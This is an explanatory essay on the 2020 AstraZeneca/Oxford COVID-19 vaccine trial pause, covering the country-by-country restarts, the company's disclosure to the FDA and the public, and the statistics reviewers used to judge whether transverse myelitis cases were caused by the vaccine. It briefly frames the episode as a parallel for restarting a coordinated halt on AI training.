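# The 2020 AstraZeneca vaccine trial pause, its separate national restarts, and the problem of lifting an AI training halt

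## The vaccine, its trials and who could stop them

On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford stopped giving their experimental COVID-19 vaccine to trial volunteers worldwide because a participant in Britain had developed transverse myelitis, a rare inflammation of the spinal cord. British volunteers were receiving injections again six days later. Trials in Brazil, South Africa and India restarted soon after, Japan's on 2 October, and the American one on 23 October, 47 days after the stop. Each country decided separately, although the vaccine was essentially the same everywhere and a single illness had prompted the pause.

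A shared halt stops the same activity in several countries at once, and lifting one can be a problem outside medicine too. If companies or governments agreed to stop training the most capable AI models, they would eventually have to decide who may start again, on what evidence, and whether one country may go before the others. People had to answer those questions under pressure in the vaccine trials, and the outcome is known.

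### One vaccine, several trials

Scientists at Oxford designed the vaccine and named it ChAdOx1 nCoV-19; AstraZeneca's code for it was AZD1222. Voysey, Clemens and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2*, describe it as a chimpanzee adenovirus carrying the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein. Adenoviruses are common viruses, many of which cause colds. The developers deleted genes that this one needs to copy itself, so it can enter a recipient's cells but not multiply there. The cells use the spike gene to make the protein for a while, and the immune system responds much as it would to the spike on a real coronavirus. In September 2020, nobody knew whether that response would keep people from getting ill. When Voysey and colleagues searched the medical literature on 23 November, they found no peer-reviewed efficacy result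 for any vaccine against the virus.

AstraZeneca handled manufacture and supply, and the two partners divided the testing by country. According to the University of Oxford's *Development of Oxford COVID-19 vaccine expands into US Phase III clinical trial* (2020), Andrew Pollard of Oxford led the trials in the United Kingdom, Brazil and South Africa, while AstraZeneca led the one in the United States and planned others in Japan and Russia. The partners expected to enrol up to 50,000 people in all. The Serum Institute of India, a manufacturer in Pune, had learned the production method from AstraZeneca and was testing its own doses.

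A trial's sponsor is the company or university legally responsible for it. AstraZeneca's *COVID-19 vaccine AZD1222 clinical trials resumed in the UK* names Oxford as the sponsor in Britain. Balfour (2020) reported in *Phase III testing of AstraZeneca's AZD1222 vaccine has begun in the US* that AstraZeneca was the sponsor in the United States. *Strategy for COVID-19 vaccination in India* lists the Serum Institute as the primary sponsor in India.

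Drug developers number their trials by phase. Phase 1 checks for early signs of harm in a small group, phase 2 measures the body's response in a larger group, and phase 3 tests whether the product works, usually in thousands of people. Developers can combine phases to save time, and these trials have labels such as phase 1/2 or 2/3.

Voysey and colleagues give the start dates of the four Oxford trials and their enrolment up to 4 November 2020, two months after the pause. The planned sizes of the two British trials come from *The 2020 Pandemic* and Cambridge Network's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine shows promise among older people in trials*. The figures for the American trial come from Falsey, Sobieszczyk and Hirsch (2021), *Phase 3 Safety and Efficacy of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) Covid-19 Vaccine*; those for the Indian one from Bioanalysis Zone's *Safety first*; and those for the Japanese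 one from Asano, Okada and colleagues (2021), *Immunogenicity and safety of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) against SARS-CoV-2 in Japan*.

| Country | Sponsor or leading institution | National regulator | Phase | Start | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, first trial | University of Oxford | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | 1/2 | 23 April 2020 | 1,112 planned; 1,077 enrolled |
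| United Kingdom, second trial | University of Oxford | MHRA | 2/3 | 28 May 2020 | 12,390 planned; 10,673 enrolled by 4 November |
| Brazil | University of Oxford | Anvisa | 3 | 23 June 2020 | 10,002 enrolled by 4 November |
| South Africa | University of Oxford | South African Health Products Regulatory Authority | 1/2 | 28 June 2020 | 2,096 enrolled by 4 November |
| India | Serum Institute of India | Drugs Controller General of India | 2/3 | 25 August 2020 | 1,600 planned |
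| United States, later also Chile and Peru | AstraZeneca | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 3 | 28 August 2020 | up to 30,000 planned; 32,451 enrolled by 15 January 2021 |
| Japan | AstraZeneca | Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency | 1/2 | still planned on 2 September 2020 | 256 enrolled |

When the pause began, the American trial had been running for nine days and the Indian trial for twelve, and the Japanese trial had barely begun. The first British volunteers had joined more than four months earlier, so nearly everything known about how people tolerated the vaccine came from Oxford's trials.

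Each trial also had its own protocol, the written plan that a regulator approves before the first injection. The American and South African protocols set the two doses four weeks apart, while the Brazilian one allowed up to twelve weeks. Volunteers in the comparison group received a meningitis vaccine in Britain, salt water in South Africa and the United States, and one dose of each in Brazil. The main part of the South African trial was for healthy adults under 66, while AstraZeneca wanted at least a quarter of its participants to be 65 or older.

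Early in the vaccine's trials, the British and South African regulators dealt with much the same dosing fault, each for its own territory. In the second British trial, two laboratory methods gave different results for the strength of a batch, and the team concluded that volunteers who joined between 31 May and 10 June had received a little under half the intended first dose. The MHRA approved a correction, Oxford amended the protocol on 5 June, and enrolment continued without a break. In South Africa, where a measuring problem meant that 44 participants received a half dose, Oxford's partners took the matter to the South African regulator, which approved a separate adjustment.

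### How a trial finds out about harm

All these trials were randomised, meaning that chance decided who received the vaccine. In Oxford's main groups, participants were equally likely to receive the vaccine or not. In the United States, AstraZeneca gave the vaccine to two participants for every one who received salt water. Oxford's statistician drew up the allocation lists in blocks, which keeps the two groups close in number at each site as people join. With large enough groups, randomisation makes the vaccinated and the unvaccinated similar in age, health and habits, so a clear excess of some illness among the vaccinated suggests that the vaccine caused it.

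Blinding protects the comparison from people's expectations. Participants in a single-blind trial do not know what they received, and in a double-blind trial the staff who look after them do not know either. Three of Oxford's four trials were single-blind. The South African one was double-blind, like the American and Japanese trials. Staff prepared the injections out of the volunteers' sight and covered the syringes with opaque material. Oxford chose a meningitis vaccine for the British comparison group because it can also cause a sore arm or a fever. Volunteers who felt nothing after a saltwater injection might have guessed what they had received.

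The drawback of blinding appears when a participant falls ill. One South African participant developed a fever above 40°C two days after an injection. Voysey and colleagues counted the episode as possibly related to vaccination, but when they published they still did not know whether that person had received the vaccine or salt water. The participant recovered quickly and took the second dose, and the blinded team did not know what that contained either.

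Trial staff record every serious adverse event, which means a death, a hospital stay, a disability or a similar harm during the trial, whether or not the product caused it. Such events are routine in a trial of twenty thousand people, and a sponsor that stopped for every one would never finish. Voysey and colleagues report 175 of them in Oxford's four trials between April and early November, close to one a day, with 84 among people who had received the vaccine and 91 in the comparison groups. Four participants died of causes other than COVID-19: a road accident, a blunt injury, a homicide and a fungal pneumonia. In the American trial, Falsey and colleagues found that 0.5 per cent of participants in each group had a serious adverse event within 28 days of a dose.

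In Oxford's trials, the doctor in charge at each site made the first judgement about what caused an event. In the end, only three of the 175 events were considered possibly related to either the vaccine or the comparison product. But a doctor at one site may see only one case of an illness. To notice that the illness is occurring too often among vaccinated people, someone must see all the cases together and know who received which product. Blinded staff cannot do that without compromising the trial.

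That is the job of a safety monitoring board, a committee of outside experts that sees the unblinded data and advises whether to stop, continue or restart. Its advice can also decide whether a trial grows. *Safety and immunogenicity of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 (AZD1222) vaccine in adults in Kenya* describes a later trial by Oxford's partners. The team gave first doses to 40 people, half of them in a comparison group, and an international board reviewed 28 days of results before the team moved on to 180 people in each group.

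A single board covered the British, Brazilian and South African trials, which made rare harms easier to detect. Suppose a vaccine injures one recipient in five thousand, and about five thousand people have been vaccinated in Britain and as many in Brazil. Two separate boards might each see one case and attribute it to chance, while a combined board would see two and investigate. The American trial had its own board, so the combined board did not oversee the largest group of participants in the programme.

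### A pause, an order and permission to restart

A monitoring board can recommend stopping a trial but cannot order it. The sponsor can pause its own trials without anyone's consent. A pause can take effect within hours and cover all the sponsor's sites, in any country. AstraZeneca called its 6 September pause "voluntary". It applied to vaccination in all the company's trials worldwide.

A regulator can also order a trial to stop. In the United States, this order is called a clinical hold, and the trial may not start or continue until the FDA lifts it. Other regulators have comparable powers under their own laws. A volunteer waiting for a second dose misses the appointment under either a sponsor's pause or a regulator's hold, but the two differ in who may end them. A sponsor under a clinical hold can supply data and argue its case, but it cannot resume the trial on its own judgement. Whether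 a sponsor may end its own pause depends on national law and on whether the regulator has stepped in since.

A trial needs approval from an ethics committee, acting on behalf of the participants, as well as from the regulator. For the second British trial, *Efficacy of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 (AZD1222) vaccine against SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern 202012/01* lists one approval from the MHRA and another from a research ethics committee in Berkshire. In the American trial, which eventually ran at 88 sites in three countries, the ethics committee at each site had to approve the protocol and all six later amendments.

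Under these arrangements, the trials can be stopped worldwide but are restarted country by country. Oxford and AstraZeneca ran every trial in the table except the Indian one and shared information with each other, so together they could stop vaccination on five continents. The Serum Institute was responsible for the Indian trial and answered to India's regulator, and a pause by AstraZeneca did not by itself bind it.

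No single decision could restart all the trials. The MHRA had licensed trials in the United Kingdom but had no power to allow trial vaccinations in São Paulo or Johannesburg. The combined monitoring board could review the British, Brazilian and South African data and form one opinion, but it could only offer that opinion to three separate authorities. When the MHRA let the British trials resume, MLO's *AstraZeneca resumes vaccine trial in UK* (2020) reported that the company was still working with health authorities elsewhere to determine when their trials might restart.

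Dividing authority this way makes sense because each regulator answers for the safety of people in its own country, who may differ from volunteers elsewhere in age, health or risk from COVID-19. A regulator may also want to see the evidence itself before it relies on a foreign agency's conclusion. But sponsors must then make the same case to several regulators, which work at different speeds and may ask for different things.

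### Timeline

*AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine trial delays*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists most of the events from July to September, and *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* gives the date the American trial restarted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | Oxford's first British trial begins |
| July 2020 | First pause, after a participant develops neurological symptoms |
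| 28 August 2020 | The American trial begins |
| 6 September 2020 | Vaccination stops worldwide |
| 9 September 2020 | AstraZeneca announces the pause |
| 12 September 2020 | The United Kingdom restarts |
| Later in September 2020 | Brazil, South Africa and India restart |
| 2 October 2020 | Japan restarts |
| 23 October 2020 | The FDA allows the American trial to restart |
| 30 December 2020 | The United Kingdom approves the vaccine for public use |

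## How the trials were stopped in July and September 2020

The September pause was the second of the summer. In July, a volunteer in Oxford's larger British trial developed neurological symptoms, and vaccination stopped and restarted without a public announcement. The September pause also began with one sick volunteer in that trial, but it covered every country and was in the news within two days.

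### The July pause

Volunteers in the British trial heard about the first illness long before the public did. A notice to them, dated 12 July, mentioned symptoms consistent with transverse myelitis, according to The New York Times' *AstraZeneca Missteps Undermined U.S. Faith in Coronavirus Vaccine* (8 December 2020). The trial stopped for several days, according to *Vaccine trial stopped after neurological symptoms detected* (Cheng, 2020). Doctors found that the volunteer had undiagnosed multiple sclerosis. An independent safety board judged her illness unrelated to the vaccine, which let the studies resume (Zimmer, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

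It is unclear whether that first pause extended beyond Britain. The New York Times described a pause in the British trial alone, while Zimmer and colleagues used the plural, AstraZeneca's "trials". If only the British trial stopped, volunteers in Brazil and South Africa kept receiving the same vaccine while doctors in Britain worked out what had made the woman ill.

Michele Meixell, a spokeswoman for AstraZeneca, told The New York Times that the company had informed the FDA on 15 July "in order to be as transparent as possible". The American trial began six weeks later. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, however, some top FDA officials did not learn of the illness. Both accounts can be true, since a safety report may reach only the staff who handle the file.

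AstraZeneca did not publicly acknowledge the July pause until 9 September, after a second pause had begun. On 30 July, one of its executives, Menelas Pangalos, told investors and analysts that the study "remains on track" and that nearly 12,000 people had received doses. This account of his remarks comes from investors' allegations in a later lawsuit, as summarised by a US judge (Oetken, in *In re AstraZeneca PLC Securities Litigation*).

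### The September pause

KVIA's *Internal AstraZeneca safety report sheds light on neurological condition* describes the second case, drawing on the company's internal safety report, which CNN obtained. The volunteer, a previously healthy woman in Britain, had her first dose in early June and her second in late August. On 2 September she tripped while running but did not fall. The next day she had difficulty walking, pain and weakness in her arms, reduced feeling in her torso and trouble using her hands. She went into hospital on 5 September. The researchers reported the case as a suspected reaction to the vaccine.

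Vaccination stopped worldwide on 6 September, a day after she entered hospital and three days after her first symptoms. Axios' *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine trial paused* (2020), written on the day the news broke, said it was unknown who had stopped the trial. AstraZeneca then issued a second statement clarifying that it had paused the trial "voluntarily", as The Wire Science noted. Its statement of 9 September also described the pause as "a routine action which has to happen" after a potentially unexplained illness. The two descriptions are consistent if the company meant that no regulator had ordered the pause but its own procedures all but required it.

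Confusion about who had stopped the trials, and when, lasted for days. On 9 September, Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a Senate panel that a clinical hold had "been placed on AstraZeneca as of yesterday", according to Ren (2020), in *AstraZeneca & Oxford University Suspend COVID-19 Vaccine Trial*. FDAnews' *AstraZeneca Resumes Phase 3 COVID-19 Vaccine Trial in UK* also dated the stop to 8 September, the day of the first press reports. By AstraZeneca's account, no regulator had imposed the pause, and injections had stopped two days before that date.

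AstraZeneca could have stopped only the British trial. The argument for a worldwide stop was that every site was using essentially the same vaccine, so each further injection would expose someone to the same unknown risk. The woman had also tolerated her first dose and fallen ill after the second, so a volunteer elsewhere who had felt fine after one injection might still fall ill after another. Hers was the second neurological illness in the same trial in about two months. If the review took only a few days, a worldwide stop would do little more than postpone some appointments. The risk was that some countries would take much longer to let their trials restart.

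### The call with the FDA on 8 September

On the afternoon of 8 September, two days into the pause, AstraZeneca officials held a conference call with the FDA about what the company would have to do to win approval for the vaccine. According to The New York Times, the company's representatives did not mention that they had stopped the trials, including the American one. Key FDA officials found out when the story broke a few hours later. The article describes the agency's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, as stunned. The US government had by then pledged more than $1 billion to AstraZeneca, partly in exchange for 300 million doses.

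The accounts of the call, how the officials learned of the pause and Hahn's reaction all come from unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions. The FDA declined to comment. Meixell replied that the company continued to share all its data with the agency "in a timely manner", which neither confirms nor denies the account of the call.

Pascal Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, had given a different account on 10 September. He said that Oxford and AstraZeneca had informed the regulators in each country as soon as the trial paused (Kahn, 2020, *COVID-19 vaccine still on track for later this year despite trial pause*). He may have been right if a notice reached the FDA's files but not the people on the call, as the unnamed sources said had happened in July. But in December, when Meixell gave an exact date for the company's July message to the FDA, the article printed no such date for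 September, though a dated notice would have been the obvious answer to the charge. On balance, the unnamed sources' account of the call is more convincing than Soriot's general assurance, but settling the matter would require the company's correspondence with the agency.

Soriot said on 24 September that Oxford had first concentrated on supplying data to the MHRA in Britain and to regulators in the other countries where it was the sponsor (Kahn, 2020, *Under fire, AstraZeneca CEO defends transparency of COVID-19 vaccine trials*). AstraZeneca then passed the data to the FDA. That may explain why the full case file arrived late, but not why AstraZeneca was silent on 8 September, since it needed no data from Oxford to tell the FDA that it had stopped its own American trial.

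### What the law required

Britain and the United States both set deadlines for reporting suspected unexpected serious adverse reactions, which are serious adverse events that someone suspects the product caused and that its known effects would not have predicted. In Britain, the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004, as they stood in 2020, gave a sponsor 7 days from learning of a fatal or life-threatening reaction to report it to the MHRA, and 15 days for any other. In the United States, section 312.32 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations also allowed 7 and 15 days. The 7 days ran from when the sponsor first received the information, but the 15 days began only when the sponsor determined that the case qualified for a report.

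British law also required a sponsor that took urgent measures to protect its volunteers to notify the MHRA in writing, normally within three days. The American rules had no matching three-day limit for a sponsor's voluntary pause.

AstraZeneca knew of the woman's illness by 6 September. Counted from that day, the 7-day reporting limit would have expired on 13 September and the 15-day limit on 21 September. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that her life was in danger, so the longer limit probably applied. If so, the company could have said nothing about the illness on the call of 8 September and still reported it on time. The British trials resumed on 12 September, so a sponsor could have stopped, investigated and restarted in one country before it had to tell the regulator in another about the illness.

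A sponsor has a reason to use some of that time, because early reports are often wrong. In July, the first volunteer's symptoms had also looked like transverse myelitis at first. A regulator that reacts to every provisional diagnosis may stop trials unnecessarily.

AstraZeneca did not need a diagnosis to report that vaccination had stopped, and only a regulator could compare its case with confidential reports from other companies. Johnson & Johnson, for example, was about to start late-stage testing in the United States of a vaccine that also used a modified adenovirus. Waiting is also risky for the sponsor, because an official who learns of a stop from the press, hours after talking to the company, has reason to wonder what else the company has left out.

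### The investor call and the public statements

STAT, a health news site, first reported the pause on 8 September. In a statement the next day, AstraZeneca announced a pause "across all trials" so that an independent committee could review "a single event of an unexplained illness". The statement did not describe the symptoms or give the volunteer's study group.

Soriot said more that same day at a closed meeting organised by the investment bank J.P. Morgan. KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Vaccine Trial Resumes In UK After Weeklong Pause*, a digest of press reports, quotes STAT's account that he told investors the woman's symptoms were consistent with transverse myelitis. He also confirmed that she had received the COVID-19 vaccine and said that she might leave hospital that day, according to Ren. Becker's Hospital Review's *AstraZeneca CEO suggests vaccine trial's suspension is its 2nd, elicits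 transparency concerns* reported that he disclosed the July pause as well. His remarks became public because three investors passed them to STAT, according to BGR.

An AstraZeneca spokesperson then told CNN that reports that Soriot had confirmed a case of transverse myelitis were incorrect, and that there would be no final diagnosis until doctors had done more tests. But STAT had reported only that the symptoms were consistent with the illness, so the spokesperson was denying a stronger claim than STAT had made.

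The company's internal safety report, dated the following day, twice described the diagnosis of transverse myelitis as "confirmed". The report is mixed evidence against the spokesperson, because AstraZeneca had marked it as initial and it also contained a neurologist's more cautious opinion that the symptoms were "consistent with" the diagnosis. The company may have used "confirmed" loosely. Even so, the doctors running the trial sites received a firmer diagnosis on 11 September than the public had heard two days earlier.

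Oxford updated its information sheet for volunteers on the same day. The sheet referred to "unexplained neurological symptoms including changed sensation or limb weakness" and did not mention transverse myelitis. South China Morning Post's *Illness that halted AstraZeneca vaccine trial unlikely to be linked to shot* called the update the university's first indication of the nature of the illness.

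| Who learned | July illness | September illness |
|---|---|---|
| British volunteers | Notice dated 12 July | Information sheet updated on 11 September |
| FDA | 15 July, according to AstraZeneca | At the time of the pause, according to Soriot; key officials only from the news on 8 September, according to unnamed sources |
| Doctors at trial sites | No date reported | Safety report sent on 11 September |
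| Investors | 9 September | Further details on 9 September |
| General public | 9 September | 8 September, through STAT |

American securities law did little to force earlier publication. On 8 September, while the trials were stopped without the public's knowledge, Soriot and the heads of eight other companies signed a pledge to put the safety of vaccinated people first. Investors later sued AstraZeneca and cited the pledge among the statements they considered misleading. Oetken dismissed the case in 2022. He held that a company has to disclose negative facts only when an insider trades on confidential information, when a statute or regulation requires disclosure, or when silence would make the company's own statements misleading. He considered the safety pledge too general for an investor to rely on. An appeal court upheld the dismissal on 16 May 2023, according to Goodwin's *Second Circuit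 Upholds Dismissal of AstraZeneca Investor Suit* (2023). The investors' complaint concerned doses and age groups, so neither court decided whether AstraZeneca should have announced the pause. But the ruling offers little support for expecting a company to announce a halt voluntarily.

### Whether to publish

On 24 September, Soriot defended the company for saying little about the case. He argued that more detail might identify the volunteer and might "unblind" the study by letting doctors work out which product some volunteers were receiving. "Medicine should not be practiced for the media," he said, adding that people had to trust the regulators. Oxford also cited patient confidentiality when CNN asked about the case.

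The privacy concern is serious because so few people develop a rare spinal illness during a vaccine trial that friends or colleagues could recognise one of them from a handful of facts. But Soriot himself had given several of those facts to J.P. Morgan's guests. Official silence also protected the woman only briefly, because CNN soon published her age and described her stumble. A short official account might have revealed less about her than the leaks did.

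The argument from blinding is weaker. Revealing one person's study group unblinds one participant among thousands, which hardly affects the comparison. News of a particular symptom could prompt other volunteers to notice and report it, whichever injection they had received, which would make a real excess in the vaccine group harder to spot. But the investigators had to accept some of this extra reporting anyway. Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told CNN that doctors at the American sites would be instructed to look out for similar symptoms.

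Soriot also said that pauses were normal in clinical trials, and on 10 September he had said that press announcements were not part of the scientific process. Publicising every pause might frighten people away from a vaccine that had caused no harm. CIDRAP's *AstraZeneca pauses COVID vaccine trial as pandemic deaths near 900,000* reported that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, praised the developers' transparency. The coalition was supporting this vaccine, however, and its praise came after STAT had made the pause public.

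Avindra Nath, a senior neurologist at the NIH, made the critics' most practical complaint. He wanted to see how his institution could help with the case, but "the lack of information makes it difficult to do so". Other critics worried about public confidence. Peter Hotez, who was developing a vaccine of his own, warned that Americans would refuse this one if AstraZeneca botched its communications, and that the distrust would spread to other vaccines. CNN reported his warning alongside its own poll, in which 40 per cent of Americans said they would not get a coronavirus vaccine. CNN conducted the poll in August, before the September pause, so it shows that distrust was already widespread but not that AstraZeneca's silence made it worse.

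AstraZeneca could have answered much of this criticism without publishing the woman's medical details. It could have announced on 6 September that it had stopped vaccination in every country because of one illness, that the cause was not yet known, and that independent experts were reviewing the case. This would not have identified or unblinded any participant. The company might have struggled to keep the pause quiet for long anyway, since staff at dozens of sites had to stop giving injections and any of them could call a reporter. By 24 September, Soriot said AstraZeneca was talking to other manufacturers about what they could reasonably disclose during the pandemic that they would normally keep confidential.

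## How reviewers judged whether the vaccine caused the illness

Two volunteers who had received the Oxford vaccine in the same British trial developed what looked like transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, one in July 2020 and the other in September. Doctors traced the July illness to multiple sclerosis, so reviewers still had to explain the September one. No laboratory test can show that a vaccine caused this kind of inflammation, so they had to infer the cause from when the symptoms began, what else might explain them, whether the vaccine could plausibly do such damage, and how many people would have fallen ill without it.

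### Judging a single case

Regulators take these questions in a standard order. The Australian medicines regulator released the form it used to assess a report of transverse myelitis after this vaccine (TGA, 2023). The assessor first had to record whether the diagnosis met a published case definition, and then whether there was strong evidence for another cause. Under the method, which the World Health Organization (WHO) developed, the assessor next considers whether earlier evidence links the vaccine to the illness and whether the illness began when such an effect would appear. If the timing fits but nobody has established a link, WHO classifies the case as "indeterminate".

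Ruling out other causes takes many tests. *Acute Transverse Myelitis (ATM)* (Román, Gracia and colleagues, 2021) describes a 72-year-old man in Panama who suddenly had trouble urinating and, three days later, weakness in all four limbs. His doctors scanned his brain and spinal cord, tested his blood for HIV, syphilis and autoimmune disease, and examined his spinal fluid for bacteria, fungi and viruses. Two nasal swabs for the coronavirus were negative, but his blood contained antibodies from a recent infection, and the doctors attributed the myelitis to that infection. A trial volunteer in 2020 could also have caught the virus, so COVID-19 was another possible cause of any such illness.

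An immune reaction usually takes days or weeks to do damage. Román and colleagues collected 43 cases of myelitis after COVID-19, and in about two thirds of those with a known interval, the neurological symptoms began ten days to six weeks after the first signs of infection. The September illness began 14 days after an injection, which fits that pattern. But this timing is weak evidence that the vaccine caused the illness, because an unrelated illness could easily have begun in the same period. Researchers often count any illness that begins within 42 days of a dose. In Oxford's trials, half the participants were followed for more than 3.4 months, or about 103 days. Someone who received two doses at least six weeks apart could have spent 84 of those days within the 42-day windows.

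Biological plausibility is weaker still. Román and colleagues suggest that coronavirus proteins, or the vaccine's adenovirus, might provoke the immune system into attacking the spinal cord, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how transverse myelitis arises. Doctors have reported it after various vaccines, according to *Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis and transverse myelitis following COVID-19 vaccination* (2024), an Australian study. Since every vaccine stimulates the immune system, a reviewer could have proposed much the same explanation for a case after the meningitis vaccine given to the comparison group.

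### The three cases

Voysey and colleagues report three cases of transverse myelitis in Oxford's trials up to 4 November 2020. The third was in a volunteer who had received the meningitis vaccine.

| Injection | Interval before the illness | First judgement | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford vaccine, first dose | 10 days | Possibly related | Unlikely to be related; the volunteer had undiagnosed multiple sclerosis |
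| Oxford vaccine, second dose | 14 days | Possibly related | Still possibly related; most likely a short area of spinal damage with no known cause |
| Meningitis vaccine | 68 days | Possibly related | Unlikely to be related |

An independent committee of neurological experts reviewed the cases after the site doctors had made the first judgement.

In the July case, the site doctor changed the assessment to "unlikely" after tests revealed that the participant had multiple sclerosis, a chronic disease in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. An attack in the spinal cord can look just like transverse myelitis. The vaccine could not have given her a disease she already had, but it might conceivably have set off an attack, which would explain why the reviewers did not call a link impossible.

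For the September case, the committee thought the most likely diagnosis was an "idiopathic, short segment, spinal cord demyelination", meaning that nerve fibres along a short length of the spinal cord had lost their insulation and doctors had found no cause. This diagnosis did not rule out the vaccine as the cause, but the woman could instead have had the same unexplained illness that strikes a few unvaccinated people every year. Reviewers could not tell which from her medical file alone, and the case was still "possibly related" when Voysey and colleagues published.

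The third illness cannot have been related to Oxford's vaccine. The site doctor had still suspected the injection, and the experts disagreed. Without the multiple sclerosis case, each group had one case of transverse myelitis, so there was no sign of an excess among the vaccinated, though two cases are far too few to rule one out.

In September, Oxford told its volunteers in an updated information sheet that independent reviewers had either considered the illnesses unlikely to be associated with the vaccine or found too little evidence to say for certain. The first finding fits the July case and the second fits the September one, but the sheet did not say which finding applied to which illness. A volunteer deciding whether to accept a second dose could not tell that the unresolved illness was the one that had just stopped the trials. A South China Morning Post headline called the September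 illness "unlikely to be linked to shot", which was more than Oxford had claimed.

### How many cases chance would produce

The next step is to estimate how unlikely one case would be if the vaccine were harmless. Voysey and colleagues had 74,341 person-months of safety data, or about 6,200 person-years, found by adding up the time since each participant's first injection. Slightly over half of the participants were in the vaccine group, which accounted for about 3,140 person-years.

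Román and colleagues cite a background rate of 1.34 to 4.6 cases per million people a year. If we round this up to 5 per million, the expected number of cases in the vaccine group is 3,140 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.016. We would therefore expect about one in 64 such trials of a harmless vaccine to have a case among the vaccinated.

The background rate may well be higher. In a *BMJ* study of neurological illness after COVID-19 vaccination, Li, Raventós and colleagues (2022) used British primary care records from 2017 to 2019 to predict how many people would develop transverse myelitis soon after a first dose even if the vaccine had no effect. They expected 7.6 cases in 384,430 person-years, or about 20 per million a year. Nobody checked the diagnoses in those records individually, so some may have been wrong. But a trial that asks volunteers to report every illness may also pick up cases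 that older surveys missed.

| Background rate per million a year | Expected cases in the vaccine group | Chance of at least one case if the vaccine is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 0.004 | 1 in 240 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 1 in 64 |
| 20 | 0.063 | 1 in 16 |

The last column shows the chance of seeing a case if the vaccine is harmless. A 1 in 64 chance does not mean a 63 in 64 chance that the vaccine is to blame, because that also depends on how likely a harmful effect seemed beforehand. Suppose reviewers had started with a 1 per cent suspicion that the vaccine gave transverse myelitis to one recipient in 10,000. A single case would raise that suspicion to about 19 per cent if the background rate were 5 per million, and to about 6 per cent if it were 20 per million. Either figure would justify an investigation, but the vaccine would still probably be harmless.

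The calculation also makes the case look more surprising than it was, because it covers only transverse myelitis, which was chosen after someone had developed it. Other rare illnesses would have caused similar alarm. Faksova, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccines and adverse events of special interest*, later monitored 13 conditions after vaccination. If each were as rare as 5 per million a year, the chance of at least one case of any of them in the vaccine group would be nearly 1 in 5. The comparison group was almost the same size, so its case of transverse myelitis was just as improbable, and the Oxford vaccine cannot have caused it.

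Reclassifying the July illness greatly changed the estimated odds that the cases were a coincidence. At a background rate of 5 per million, the chance of two or more cases in the vaccine group is about 1 in 8,000. Excluding the July case is fair only if the background rate also excludes people whose myelitis turned out to be multiple sclerosis. Otherwise, reviewers would be using a stricter definition for the trial than for the general population.

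Román and colleagues were much more alarmed, calling three cases among 11,636 participants "extremely high" compared with 0.5 cases per million people with COVID-19. But their three cases include the multiple sclerosis case and the one in the comparison group, and the 11,636 participants are only those in the main efficacy analysis, while the safety analysis covered more than 23,000. They got the 0.5 per million by dividing the 43 cases they found, nearly all in published reports, by 86 million known infections. Most doctors who treat a patient with myelitis never publish a report, so the true rate after infection must be higher, perhaps many times higher.

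### What one case could not exclude

The data were compatible with both a harmless vaccine and a fairly dangerous one. Of the 12,021 people in the safety analysis's vaccine group, one had a case of spinal inflammation that reviewers could not explain. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk runs from about 1 in 475,000 to about 1 in 2,200. At the upper limit, researchers would expect between five and six cases in a group of that size, and would see one or none only 2.5 per cent of the time. A country that vaccinated ten million people at that level of risk would expect about 4,500 cases.

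The interval is based on every case after vaccination, including any that would have happened anyway, so it does not depend on whether the vaccine caused this one. Even with no cases among 12,021 people, the upper limit would still have been about 1 in 3,300.

All these totals run to 4 November, after every country had restarted. In September, the reviewers had data on fewer vaccinated people, followed for less time. If half as many people had received the vaccine by then, the upper limit would have been about 1 in 1,100.

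Reviewers could answer some questions with a few more weeks of work. Doctors could repeat scans and wait for slow laboratory results, and in the July case further investigation changed the diagnosis. Reviewers could look for similar illnesses in trials of related vaccines, as the FDA did that autumn. They could also keep monitoring people who had already had an injection. A harm that affected one recipient in a few hundred within six weeks would probably appear during a long pause, without anyone receiving another dose.

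A very rare risk is different, because the estimate is limited by the number of people vaccinated, which does not grow during a pause. To exclude a risk of 1 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 300,000 vaccinated people with no cases among them. Even the 50,000 participants planned worldwide would have been far too few. A regulator that insisted on ruling out such a risk first could never have let the trials restart. Patone, Handunnetthi and colleagues (2021), in *Neurological complications after first dose of COVID-19 vaccines and SARS-CoV-2 infection*, also note that the trials in general were too small to detect rare harms.

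### What later studies found

Once countries had authorised the vaccine, researchers could look for rare illnesses among millions of recipients. Faksova and colleagues analysed health records from ten sites in eight countries, covering 99 million people who had received various COVID-19 vaccines. They used data from earlier years to estimate how many cases of each illness to expect, allowing for age and sex, and compared that with the number recorded in the 42 days after a dose. After a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine, transverse myelitis was 1.91 times as common as expected, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.22 to 2.84.

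That result is statistically significant, but it fell short of the team's threshold for a priority warning, which required the lower limit of the interval to be above 1.5. Faksova and colleagues caution that some results below the threshold may still be real. The width of the interval implies about 24 cases where the team expected 12 or 13. The study covered more than 12 million first doses, so the excess is roughly one case per million.

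The Australian researchers followed this up with a self-controlled case series. This method studies only people who developed the illness and compares how often it began soon after vaccination with how often it began at other times in the same people, so lasting differences between people, such as inherited risk, cannot distort the result. According to SPS's *Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis and transverse myelitis following COVID-19 vaccination*, a summary by a British health service body, the rate after a first dose was 2.49 times the usual rate. The confidence interval, 1.07 to 5.79, only just excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The researchers put the absolute risk at 1.82 cases per million doses and found no increase after mRNA vaccines, which use a different technology.

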